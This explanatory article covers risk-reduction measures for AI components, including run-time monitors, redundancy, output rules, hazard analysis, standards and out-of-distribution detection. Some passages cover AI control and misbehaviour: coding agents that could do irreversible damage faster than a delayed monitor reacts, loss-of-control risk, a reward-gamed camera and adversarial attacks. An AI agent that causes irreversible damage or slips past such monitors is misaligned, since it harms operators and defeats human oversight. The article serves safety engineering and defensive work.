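# Reducing the risk of AI components: run-time monitoring, redundancy and rules on outputs

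## What is a risk-reduction measure for an AI component?

An AI component is a trained model, with its input and output processing, that performs one function inside a larger system. Examples are a detector that finds people in camera images of a factory floor and a language model that picks a software agent's next command. The rest of the system, with its motors, brakes, databases and access rights, turns the component's outputs into effects, some of which can injure people or destroy things. A risk-reduction measure is anything engineers add or change to make such harm less frequent or less severe. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines the term just as broadly, as an action or means to eliminate hazards or reduce risks.

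The guide ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. Examples of inherently safe design are a robot arm too light and slow to hurt anyone, and a software agent without the access rights to delete customer records. Safe design comes first because even well-designed guards sometimes fail, people get round them, and users do not always follow instructions. Run-time monitoring, redundancy and rules on outputs all belong to the second rank, so engineers use them for risks that safe design cannot remove. For example, making a robotaxi too slow to injure anyone would leave it of little use as a taxi.

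### Hazard, risk and safe state

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an arm in motion while a person stands within its reach. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its expected frequency, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat it as the product of the two. The frequency depends on how often people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether they can still avoid the harm. For example, a worker who can step back from a slow arm faces less risk than one with a wall behind him. If the severity is fixed, engineers limit the risk by bounding the frequency.

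A safe state is a condition in which the system does not cause the harm in question. For the robot arm, standing still is usually enough. A state that prevents one harm may still allow another. For example, a car stopped on a railway crossing is harmless to pedestrians but in serious danger from trains. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the measures are in place. ISO/IEC treat some residual risk as unavoidable in every product and aim for a level that is tolerable, meaning that society accepts it in the given context. They also require care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk. Emergency braking that reacts to shadows, for instance, may spare some pedestrians but cause rear-end collisions.

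### From fault to failure

Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" for different stages of things going wrong, though ordinary speech mixes them up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A fault is the cause of an error. An error is the incorrect part of the system's internal state. A failure is the event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service.

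If a memory cell in the people detector's processor sticks at zero, the fault is dormant until a program reads the cell. A wrong number then enters the calculation, which is an error. Many errors have no further effect, because later values overwrite them or nothing uses them. If this one reaches the output, the detector reports an empty floor where a person is standing, and the detector has failed. For the robot's controller, the detector's failure is an external fault. It puts an error into the controller's map of the floor, the arm keeps moving, and the whole robot has failed.

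Risk-reduction measures can act at any stage between a fault and a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe four states a system can be in: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. Fault avoidance keeps the system in the OK state. Fault tolerance returns it from error to OK before anyone notices. Failure management makes sure that if the system does fail, it fails safely, as when a defective train comes to a halt. Detection can itself go wrong, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

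### Harm with nothing broken

The stuck memory cell is a random hardware fault. In this kind of fault, a part wears out or radiation flips a bit, and one unit fails while others of the same make keep working. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical duplicates as a defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They call for separate designs to defend against reproducible design faults, since two copies of the same design give the same wrong answer.

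A trained model can give a wrong output even when the hardware and code work as intended. The fault has been in the model since training and lies dormant until an input triggers it. Every copy of the model has the fault, and fixing it means changing the design or the training. Safety standards call this a systematic failure. The main international text on the problem in AI is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces without changes. It offers guidance but sets no requirements. When it came out, mature safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it. A successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to set requirements, according to the German standards institute's project description for the first part (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). The third part, a volume of worked examples (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*),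 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

Gaps in the training data are the most obvious cause. A model cannot learn what is missing from its data, and it learns the rest imperfectly. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, adds that training favours common cases over rare ones and that models pick up accidental regularities. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Human annotators also make mistakes, and a missing or misplaced box around an object in a training image can degrade the detector.

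Conditions also change after training. Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data, can occur even inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate. A medical imaging model from a university hospital may do worse among military veterans or rural patients. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the correct answer for the same inputs. Data drift can occur when a technician installs a new sensor with a different bias voltage. Concept drift can occur when a model uses distance measurements to judge how close a worker may safely stand to a machine, and the factory then runs the machine faster. The model's answer is now wrong, even though the measurements look the same as before.

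Such changes are common on roads. In June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). When a ramp that was open last week is closed today, conditions have changed, even if the cameras work well.

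Attackers can craft inputs that exploit weaknesses ordinary testing may miss. For example, they can compute a change to an image that is too small for a person to see but makes the model give a different answer. Researchers have produced similar effects with stickers on physical objects. Attacks on one model often work on others with a different architecture, so a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. In 2025, the National Academies found that researchers had not got much beyond 70 percent accuracy on RobustBench, a well-established test of resistance to such attacks. Attackers can also tamper with the training data.

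The remaining cause, a vague specification, is harder to see. Programmers can write down what conventional software must do and check the code against that specification. For a trained model, the training examples largely serve as the specification, and they can't cover every combination of inputs. If training uses a reward, the reward may also be a poor measure of what the designers want. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which follows them with its sensors and misses events elsewhere.

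### A fault that no sensor could reveal

Waymo's school bus recall is an example of this in service. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, concerns vehicles that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and then drove on too early. The software was meant to keep a vehicle stopped for a school bus, but also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses, and these two goals conflicted. The feature for not blocking priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release of August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, and it began to treat Waymo's vehicles as being in the bus's way and moved them.

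In the language of fault and failure, the new predictor activated a dormant conflict between goals. Waymo did not state in the filing how much of the predictor is a trained model, so the case cannot be clearly attributed to a learning error. It does clearly show that a system can create a risk of harm without any component breaking. The sensors remained fully functional, no collision occurred, and the defect was present in all 3,067 vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many failures of complex systems arise this way, from unforeseen interactions between components that each meet their requirements.

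Waymo validated its corrected software before release and had installed it on all affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. A year later, the regulator nevertheless opened a query into whether the correction was adequate (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The agency said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17 (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating an incident of January 12, 2026 in Austin, along with similar ones there. None of this proves that the fix failed. The query is not a finding, the later incidents may have other causes, and Waymo reports no citations since March.

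### Why not just improve the model?

TR 5469 favours an architecture that can tolerate a failure without losing its safety properties over work on the quality of the AI alone. The reason is that risk mitigations are harder to check in a trained model than in conventional safety software. In conventional software, engineers match each risk with one or more mitigations and test these separately. In a trained model, adding training data to reduce one risk can change the model's behaviour on all the others, and no test isolates the effect of those data. Tests based on the structure of the code are also much less useful, because the structure of a neural network does not correspond to the structure of the problem.

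Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same view by starting from reliability requirements. Critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish that, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They would instead place trust in simpler components around the model.

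Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a difficulty with this position. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect where the other cars are, and that usually takes another learned model. Fault tolerance also depends on a clear safety requirement, because without one nobody can tell when the system has entered an error state. A vague specification therefore weakens the guard as well as the model. The preference for architecture seems right to me only because it moves the burden of proof to parts that are often, though not always, easier to check.

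Robust training still helps because it leaves fewer errors for the surrounding measures to catch, but it does not handle the errors that remain. Engineers can train on rotated, shifted or noisy images, on simulated hardware errors, or on the worst perturbations an attacker could compute. Each of these makes the model less sensitive to a kind of disturbance that engineers foresaw. Some methods also yield a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the model's classification, but such proofs remain difficult to extend to large networks.

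### The three families of measures

TR 5469 groups the architectures into three families. Designers can combine them, and sometimes one is sufficient.

A backup with detection and switching keeps a simpler function, built without AI, in reserve. This function may be another controller or simply power-off. During operation, a run-time monitor checks the AI component's inputs, internal state or outputs and raises an alarm when it detects a problem, and the system then switches to the backup. Whatever the system does instead of relying on the component is its fallback. The monitor may itself use AI, in which case engineers have to show that it is independent enough of the component it monitors. In a machine that moves, the switch has to happen while a safe state is still reachable, because momentum can carry the machine into danger after the backup has taken over.

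Supervision leaves the AI component in control and keeps its outputs within limits. An output rule is a condition that an output must satisfy before the system acts on it. In the simplest case, a conventional safety function computes an acceptable range for the current situation and limits the output to that range, for example by lowering the arm's permitted speed as a person approaches. Some engineers call this a safety cage. If the range is too narrow, the safety function effectively determines the output and the AI component adds little. A monitor or output rule, together with the fallback or correction it triggers, forms a guard.

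Redundancy means using more than one component or computation for the same function, with a voter or an averaging step to determine the final output. If one of three separately trained detectors errs, the other two can outvote it. Copies of one model would share its faults, so designers add diversity, which means making the redundant components deliberately different by using different training data, labelling rules, sensors or teams. Diversity is meant to prevent common-cause failure, in which several components fail from the same cause.

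All three measures also apply to software. A company might give a language-model agent a monitor that passes suspicious sessions to a human, a rule that blocks deletions outside a scratch folder, and a second model that has to agree before a payment goes out.

### What a backup is worth

Suppose the people detector faces 100 dangerous situations a year, moments when someone really is in the arm's path, and misses 1 in 100. That gives one dangerous miss a year. The factory now adds a laser scanner that cuts the power when it senses a person, and the scanner misses 1 in 50. This 1 in 50 is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective measure fails when it is needed. If the scanner is fully independent of the detector, the residual rate is

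100 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.02 dangerous misses a year,

or one in fifty years on average, which is far too rare to confirm by waiting. To reach the same figure without the scanner, the detector would have to miss only 1 situation in 5,000. Training that halved the detector's misses would bring the rate down to 0.5 without the scanner, and to 0.01 with it.

The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the scanner is as good at catching the situations the detector misses as it is at catching the rest. Over a year, the scanner misses two of the 100 situations and the detector misses one. The one the detector misses could also be one of the two the scanner misses. If a shared weakness makes this happen every time, the scanner removes no risk.

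It also assumes that the fallback works, meaning that once the scanner senses a person, the arm stops before touching anyone. If the stop comes too late in 1 of every 20 cases in which the scanner responds, the rate is 100 × 1/100 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 0.069 a year. That is more than three times the first answer, even though the scanner is the same.

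## How does a risk analysis lead to the choice of a measure?

In the factory example, the laser scanner was already there, and the calculation only estimated how much it reduced the risk. On a real project, engineers start with a harm and have not yet chosen a measure. They ask which hazard can lead to the harm, what the AI component would have to do wrong to create that hazard (its failure mode), and why it might do so (the cause). They also decide how rare the harm has to become. The cause determines which measures can work, and the required reduction determines how dependable the chosen measure has to be.

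### From a missed stop sign to a requirement

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows this route for a trained model that finds road signs in an automated car's camera images. BSI, the British standards body, published the example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. The model can miss a stop sign, report one that is not there, or give the wrong position for a real one. If it misses a stop sign, the car may drive through a junction without stopping. A false report can cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision. If the position is wrong, a car on a motorway may obey a sign meant for the exit.

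Engineers first express the required risk reduction as a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. They divide it by the number of stop signs the car meets in that distance to get the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. If the limit were one miss and the car met 200 signs, it could miss 1 in 200. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the engineers also decide how many detections the car needs before it brakes and how far from the sign it has to start braking. Hawkins arrives at three requirements. The detector must find the sign in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report false signs in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

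A branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, so the detector's misses are not independent. If they were, a detector that succeeds in 95 percent of frames would miss five in a row only about once in three million tries. But a detector that detects 19 signs out of 20 in every frame, and the twentieth in none, also scores 95 percent, and it misses one sign in 20 completely. Hawkins therefore adds that performance must hold across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction.

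Developers then need a figure they can use in training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses, false reports and position errors, and sets a minimum of 0.90. Someone still has to show that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements. The technical report TR 5469 warns that such metrics discard information and can hide safety problems. In this case, a model could score higher by making fewer false reports while missing more signs.

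In tests with artificial haze, the selected model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, so thicker fog remains a known cause of failure after training. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers must report such limits to the engineers responsible for the whole car, who can look for a measure outside the model. An image check could reject poor frames and trigger a safe state. The car could also combine the camera's output with its GPS position and a map to estimate whether a stop sign is likely there. Fog does not affect the map, but the map will not show newly placed temporary signs.

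### Methods of analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the individual components of a system. For each one, analysts list the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure on the rest of the system, and the likely causes. For the people detector in the factory, the list would include missing a person, detecting one who isn't there, getting a person's position wrong and answering too late. The late answer is easy to overlook, and it needs its own measure, such as a timer that stops the arm when no answer arrives. TR 5469 also applies FMEA to the training process, where it can reveal sources of bias before the model is deployed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that FMEA is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact, because analysts examine components one at a time.

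A fault tree works the other way, from one unwanted event down to the combinations of failures that can cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures of which one is enough. The factory's arm hits someone if the detector misses the person AND either the scanner misses them too OR the arm stops too late. With the earlier figures, a scanner miss in 1 of 50 cases and a late stop in 1 of 20, this happens 0.069 times a year. Halving the scanner's misses lowers the rate only to about 0.06, while halving the late stops lowers it to about 0.045. The factory should therefore improve the brake before it buys a better scanner. A fault tree can also reveal that both sides of an AND gate have a common cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, in which case multiplying their separate probabilities would be invalid.

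System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, so unlike a fault tree, it does not need a definite failure at the end of each branch. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards behind them, then draw a diagram showing who or what gives each command, what receives it, and what information comes back. They work out when each command would be unsafe, whether because it is missing, is wrong for the situation, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. They then look for what could cause each unsafe command and write constraints to prevent it.

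A list of sensor failures would not have included Waymo's school bus problem, because no sensor had failed. In STPA, however, "drive on" is an unsafe command whenever the bus has its stop arm out, whatever the reason for giving it. The resulting constraint, that the car must not move off until the arm is in, is almost an output rule already. The analysts would still have to decide which goal takes priority when the car also seems to be blocking the bus.

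Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they identify is that the safeguards do not match the capabilities of the deployed model. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must match or exceed those capabilities at all times. They also question whether monitoring with a delay of 30 minutes is adequate when agents act quickly. If an agent can do irreversible damage within a minute, a more accurate monitor with the same delay will not prevent it, so the company needs a measure that can block the command before it runs.

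STPA produces no probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. They still consider a numerical model unworkable for a catastrophic loss of control over AI, because there are no past cases and no accepted way to divide the path to such a loss into steps. But engineers can count demands and misses for the factory robot. STPA is therefore most useful for finding hazards and constraints, and a fault tree is most useful for comparing measures once figures are available.

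### Which measure suits which cause?

The table matches common causes of failure with measures against them. Most of the entries come from TR 5469.

| Cause | Measures | What they leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Wider training data; input monitors | Gaps within the range of the training data; familiar-looking inputs that the model still gets wrong |
| Confident error | Calibrated confidence scores; output rules; comparison with a different model or sensor | Wrong outputs that look plausible; errors that both sources share |
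| Drift | Drift detection; retraining; records of performance in use | Harm before the change shows up in the data; a new correct answer behind unchanged inputs; faulty updates |
| Hostile input | Training on simulated attacks; input filters; protection of training data | New kinds of attack; attacks that also work on a second model |
| Hardware fault | Error-detecting codes; repeated calculation with a vote; duplicate hardware | Permanent faults that affect every repetition on the same chip; all errors of the model itself |
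| Wrong specification | STPA; scenario tests; a separate safety function with its own requirement | Hazards that nobody thought of; monitors built to the same wrong specification |

A project does not need to cover every row. For example, TR 5469 accepts that protection against hostile input may be unnecessary if an attack could hurt only the possible attackers. It also notes that resistance to attack can conflict with other safety properties. A filter that removes an attacker's noise from an image might also remove the faint outline of a person in the dark.

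The hazard analysis also determines what the data should contain. For each risk the analysis identifies, TR 5469 calls for checking whether the test data include the situation, cover its reasonable variations and contain enough examples, and whether the model's answers stay stable under small changes. Rare events with severe consequences may need to appear more often in the data than they do in reality, in proportion to their risk. Training may still not produce the intended behaviour, so the table pairs data with measures outside the model.

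### Remove, protect, warn

Before choosing a measure from the table, engineers should ask whether they can eliminate the hazard through design, because ISO/IEC ranks safe design above protective devices and warnings.

On ships that run on compressed hydrogen, for example, the gas is dangerous when it collects in an enclosed space. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) cites guidelines that recommend placing the refuelling station on open deck and keeping its volume small. This changes the setting so that leaking gas disperses. Leak detectors and shutdown valves then protect against the remaining risk, and displays in the control room inform the operators. For a software agent, engineers can often change the task instead. An agent that marks customer records for deletion and leaves the deleting to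 someone else can do less damage than one that deletes them.

TR 5469 covers only the middle step, protection, and gives no method for using AI in the other two. Its classification of roles still helps with redesign, because it shows how much depends on the AI component in each role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the running safety system, with automated decisions | A detector that stops the robot arm |
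| A2 | Part of the running safety system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses a worn sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that generates the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A planner whose routes bring the arm near people more or less often |
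| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A stock forecast on an isolated computer |

TR 5469 combines these levels with three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. One component can span several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs to Class II or III.

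At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class, since the AI cannot affect the safety function. At every other level, TR 5469 identifies no adequate set of methods for Class III. It also allows learning during operation only at level D. A designer who wants to use a Class III model therefore has a strong reason to separate it completely from the safety function.

### How much credit does a safety mechanism earn?

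The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) give refineries and chemical plants a procedure for choosing a measure. The procedure assigns a level of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1, which indicates how strictly a company must avoid dangerous errors by the AI component. The level depends on the severity of the possible harm and on what people do with the output.

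Suppose a model inspects pictures of pipes for corrosion, and missing a corroded patch could cause serious injuries. If the model only supplies extra information for an inspector's own judgement, it gets level 0.2. If its output goes directly into maintenance decisions, or an inspector merely confirms it, the simple table gives no level, and the company must carry out a full assessment or change the design. If an error could kill someone, the table gives no level for any of these arrangements.

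An "external safety mechanism" is hardware or software that monitors the AI component's output and limits or overrides it when necessary. Using one lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. The mechanism must run at all times, and its developers must be able to show by conventional methods that it is safe. For the pipe inspection, it might be a rule that overrides "no corrosion" when a thickness gauge gives a low reading. An interlock that shuts the plant down at a fixed pressure doesn't count, because it works regardless of what the model does. If such an independent system already ensures safety, the guidelines may set no safety requirements for the AI component.

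The one-step credit is simple to apply, but a mechanism that catches few of the model's dangerous errors gets the same credit as one that catches nearly all of them. Companies that use the guidelines should therefore check separately that the mechanism catches the errors their model makes.

For the full assessment, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes uses safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade from 1 to 4 how dependable a safety function must be. A SIL 1 function that is seldom needed may fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the times it is called on. Under the Council's guidelines, machine learning may not be used for functions that require SIL 2 or higher. If the factory has one dangerous miss a year and the tolerable rate is one in 50 years, its backup may fail 1 time in 50, which is within SIL 1. If the tolerable rate is one in 500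 years, the backup needs SIL 2, and the factory would have to use a conventional device or redesign the task. For software, the guidelines use these probabilities only as a reference, because the underlying standard prescribes development techniques rather than a failure rate.

### A worked case: hydrogen on a ship

Flehmig and colleagues designed their system for refuelling ships with hydrogen from the shore. Some leaks occur inside the vessel, in the space where the fuel line connects to the tank, so an open deck does not remove the whole hazard. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, ignites very easily and burns at any concentration between 4 and 75 percent in air. An emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when sensors detect a concentration of 4 percent. The shutdown uses conventional logic and has to achieve the required safety integrity on its own.

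The shutdown is already there to prevent an explosion, but it is the last barrier, and using it is costly and disruptive. The AI system's job is therefore to warn operators early enough to slow the refuelling, turn on ventilation or start the sprinklers. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then forecasts how the gas will spread, with an uncertainty range for each forecast. The operators decide what to do, and the shutdown works even if the forecast is wrong.

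The designers chose further measures according to the cause of the risk. For faulty sensor data, an input guard applies expert-written rules to find missing values, wrong formats and signals that never change. For unfamiliar inputs, a separate monitor checks for readings unlike the training data and for unusual behaviour inside the models. For confident errors, the display shows the range of uncertainty, and operators should act cautiously when it is wide. Little training data covered leaks above 1 gram per second, so forecasts for such leaks should prompt manual supervision.

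The test results support the decision to keep the AI advisory. Its forecasts of hydrogen concentration were off by 1.8 percentage points on average when the researchers supplied the true leak rate, and by 2.5 points with the estimated rate, which is all a ship would have. The larger error is more than half of the 4 percent limit the forecast is meant to anticipate. The error may be smaller near the limit, because the data include concentrations of up to 31 percent. The forecast ranges were cautious, since those meant to contain 95 percent of the measurements contained 99 percent. But they were almost 13 points wide on average, so many would include the limit and give operators little guidance.

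One possible cause of failure still has no clear answer. The system fixes its estimate of the leak rate after ten seconds and assumes that the leak stays constant. If a seal then tears further, the forecast will be too low, and the sensor data could still pass every rule in the input guard. The emergency shutdown covers the danger, but the early warning may not come. The training data also came from a channel 5.8 metres long, and Flehmig and colleagues state that the trained model cannot simply be used on a ship.

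Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D, based on their own interpretation of TR 5469. Level C seems to fit better, because the forecast is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C would add requirements and rule out learning during operation. They present the design as a baseline for further risk assessment, which would be the place to settle the classification.

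### What do standards and the law require?

None of the main texts prescribes a particular measure. ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins summarises it, requires developers to justify their choice of AI technology and to define sufficient measures in the architecture, the development process or both. They must also provide an argument that the chosen combination is effective. TR 5469 sets no requirements, and Flehmig and colleagues list its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a committee draft still under development.

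The EU AI Act makes the order of preference a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 9 of the 2024 text, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. They must then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and overall. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as an optional way to achieve this. It also requires measures against manipulated training data and hostile inputs where appropriate. Neither article sets a numerical target, so providers have to derive one from their own analysis.

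These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated that October, gives the new dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Providers who follow harmonised standards, which the EU recognises for this purpose, will be presumed to comply. Only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the European Parliament lists the rest as still in development.

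The amendment removed machinery, such as the factory robot, from the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP explains that this was done so that manufacturers would not have to assess the same safety component twice. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

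## How can a monitor tell during operation that an AI component is going wrong?

During testing, engineers know the right answer for every input and can count the errors. Once the people detector is running in the factory, nothing confirms that a floor it reports as empty is empty. A run-time monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs, such as an input unlike the training data, unusual values inside the network, low confidence, or an output that makes no physical sense. A monitor that relies on these signs can miss errors, and it can raise false alarms even when several signs appear together.

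### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research is about detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It assumes that a model does well on data like its training data and poorly on everything else. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by which of the model's errors it catches, because unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones the model gets wrong.

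One example is a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. It labels 93.7 percent of the original test pictures correctly. As the pictures get brighter, its accuracy falls to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9 percent, with no obvious point at which a picture becomes unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every picture at the first level of brightening would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. It would also miss the errors on 6.3 percent of the original pictures, because those pictures closely resemble the training data.

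Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would help. They mixed ordinary test pictures with unfamiliar ones in 27 combinations and ran two networks on each. Since they knew which pictures were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that always told the two apart. When the unfamiliar pictures showed new kinds of object, which the networks could not label correctly, the perfect detector still missed more than 7 percent of all errors in at least half of the experiments. It did worse with altered pictures and with pictures designed to fool the networks, where it also rejected many correct answers. Real detectors do worse than this perfect one, and *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for unfamiliar input did less well at detecting failures.

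### Distance from the training data

A monitor should still raise an alarm on unfamiliar input, because nobody has tested the model on it. The simplest input monitors check whether values fall within set ranges. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built two of these for a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain, which, for example, limits roll to 10 degrees. The other measures the brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of these measurements falls in the extreme tails of the training data, such as the outermost 1 percent.

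Separate ranges cannot catch an odd combination of normal values. The Mahalanobis distance can. For each class c, engineers take the features that describe the training examples and compute their average μ_c. They also compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input x with features z, the squared distance is

D(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

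If a single feature has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a value of 130 gives D = 3² = 9. If two features normally rise together, such as a current and a voltage, a high current at a low voltage gives a large D even if each value is common by itself.

To set the threshold τ, engineers compute D for familiar examples that they held back from training, and choose τ so that D exceeds it for only 1 percent of them. The monitor raises an alarm when D(x) > τ, so the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs is about 1 percent. Engineers cannot set the miss rate this way, because it depends on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has collected yet.

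A monitor's miss rate can be very high when it uses features from the network it monitors, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network learns only the features that help it separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A monitor using the Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, which is the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5.

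Results from one application also transfer poorly to another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), an audit covering 17 kinds of image data, found that the Mahalanobis distance did best on average but failed badly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The method whose worst result was least bad still failed badly on two other datasets. The audit also found that one picture labelled as far from ImageNet in a traditional test set was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet picture.

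Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, compared four input monitors on a network that estimates the position of a motor's rotor from currents and voltages. They disturbed the signals in several ways, and no monitor caught every disturbance. A simplified distance measure did best on wrongly scaled signals, the Mahalanobis distance on delayed signals and a histogram method on constant offsets, but none met the requirements. All four also missed brief signal dropouts, though no alarm was needed for these because the network's error stayed within the permitted 3 degrees more than 95 percent of the time.

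Another approach is to train a separate generative model on the inputs alone. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, did this for a classifier that labels brain-wave recordings as normal or abnormal. Their generative model learns to turn random noise into realistic recordings. When the model is run backwards, it turns familiar recordings into ordinary noise and unfamiliar ones into noise with the wrong statistics. The monitor can test for this difference. When they changed the sampling rate of the recordings, the test reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, while the classifier's own confidence did no better than about 0.5. When they filtered out only the slowest waves, the test reached 0.60. Bomatter and Gouk helped to develop the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

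Li and colleagues doubt that generative models solve the problem, and one of Bomatter and Gouk's results supports this doubt. The most direct way to use such a model is to flag recordings to which it assigns a low probability. On strongly smoothed recordings, this method had an AUROC of 0.016, so it nearly always rated the smoothed recording as more probable than a real one. The success of the other test therefore depends on how it uses the generative model.

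Speed also limits the choice of monitor. Bomatter and Gouk's method takes 100 calculation steps for each two-second segment, which is easier to allow for in a clinic than on a robot arm. Many simpler monitors are fast enough for machines. Most of those timed in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) needed at most a few milliseconds per image.

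A monitor can't detect some changes by checking each input on its own. If a camera lens slowly gets dirty, each image may stay within the normal range while the average drifts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detecting such changes as a separate task, in which the monitor compares the distribution of data over time.

### Values inside the network

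Internal monitors check the values a network computes on the way to its output. To build a box monitor, for example, engineers group similar training examples and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer for each group. These ranges define a box for each group. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a new input's values fall outside every box. The check is fast because it needs only simple comparisons.

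Training examples that the model gets wrong tend to be outliers, and they enlarge the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left these examples out of a simple version with no grouping, the average share of errors caught rose from 75 to 77 percent. The share of alarms that were justified stayed at 68 percent.

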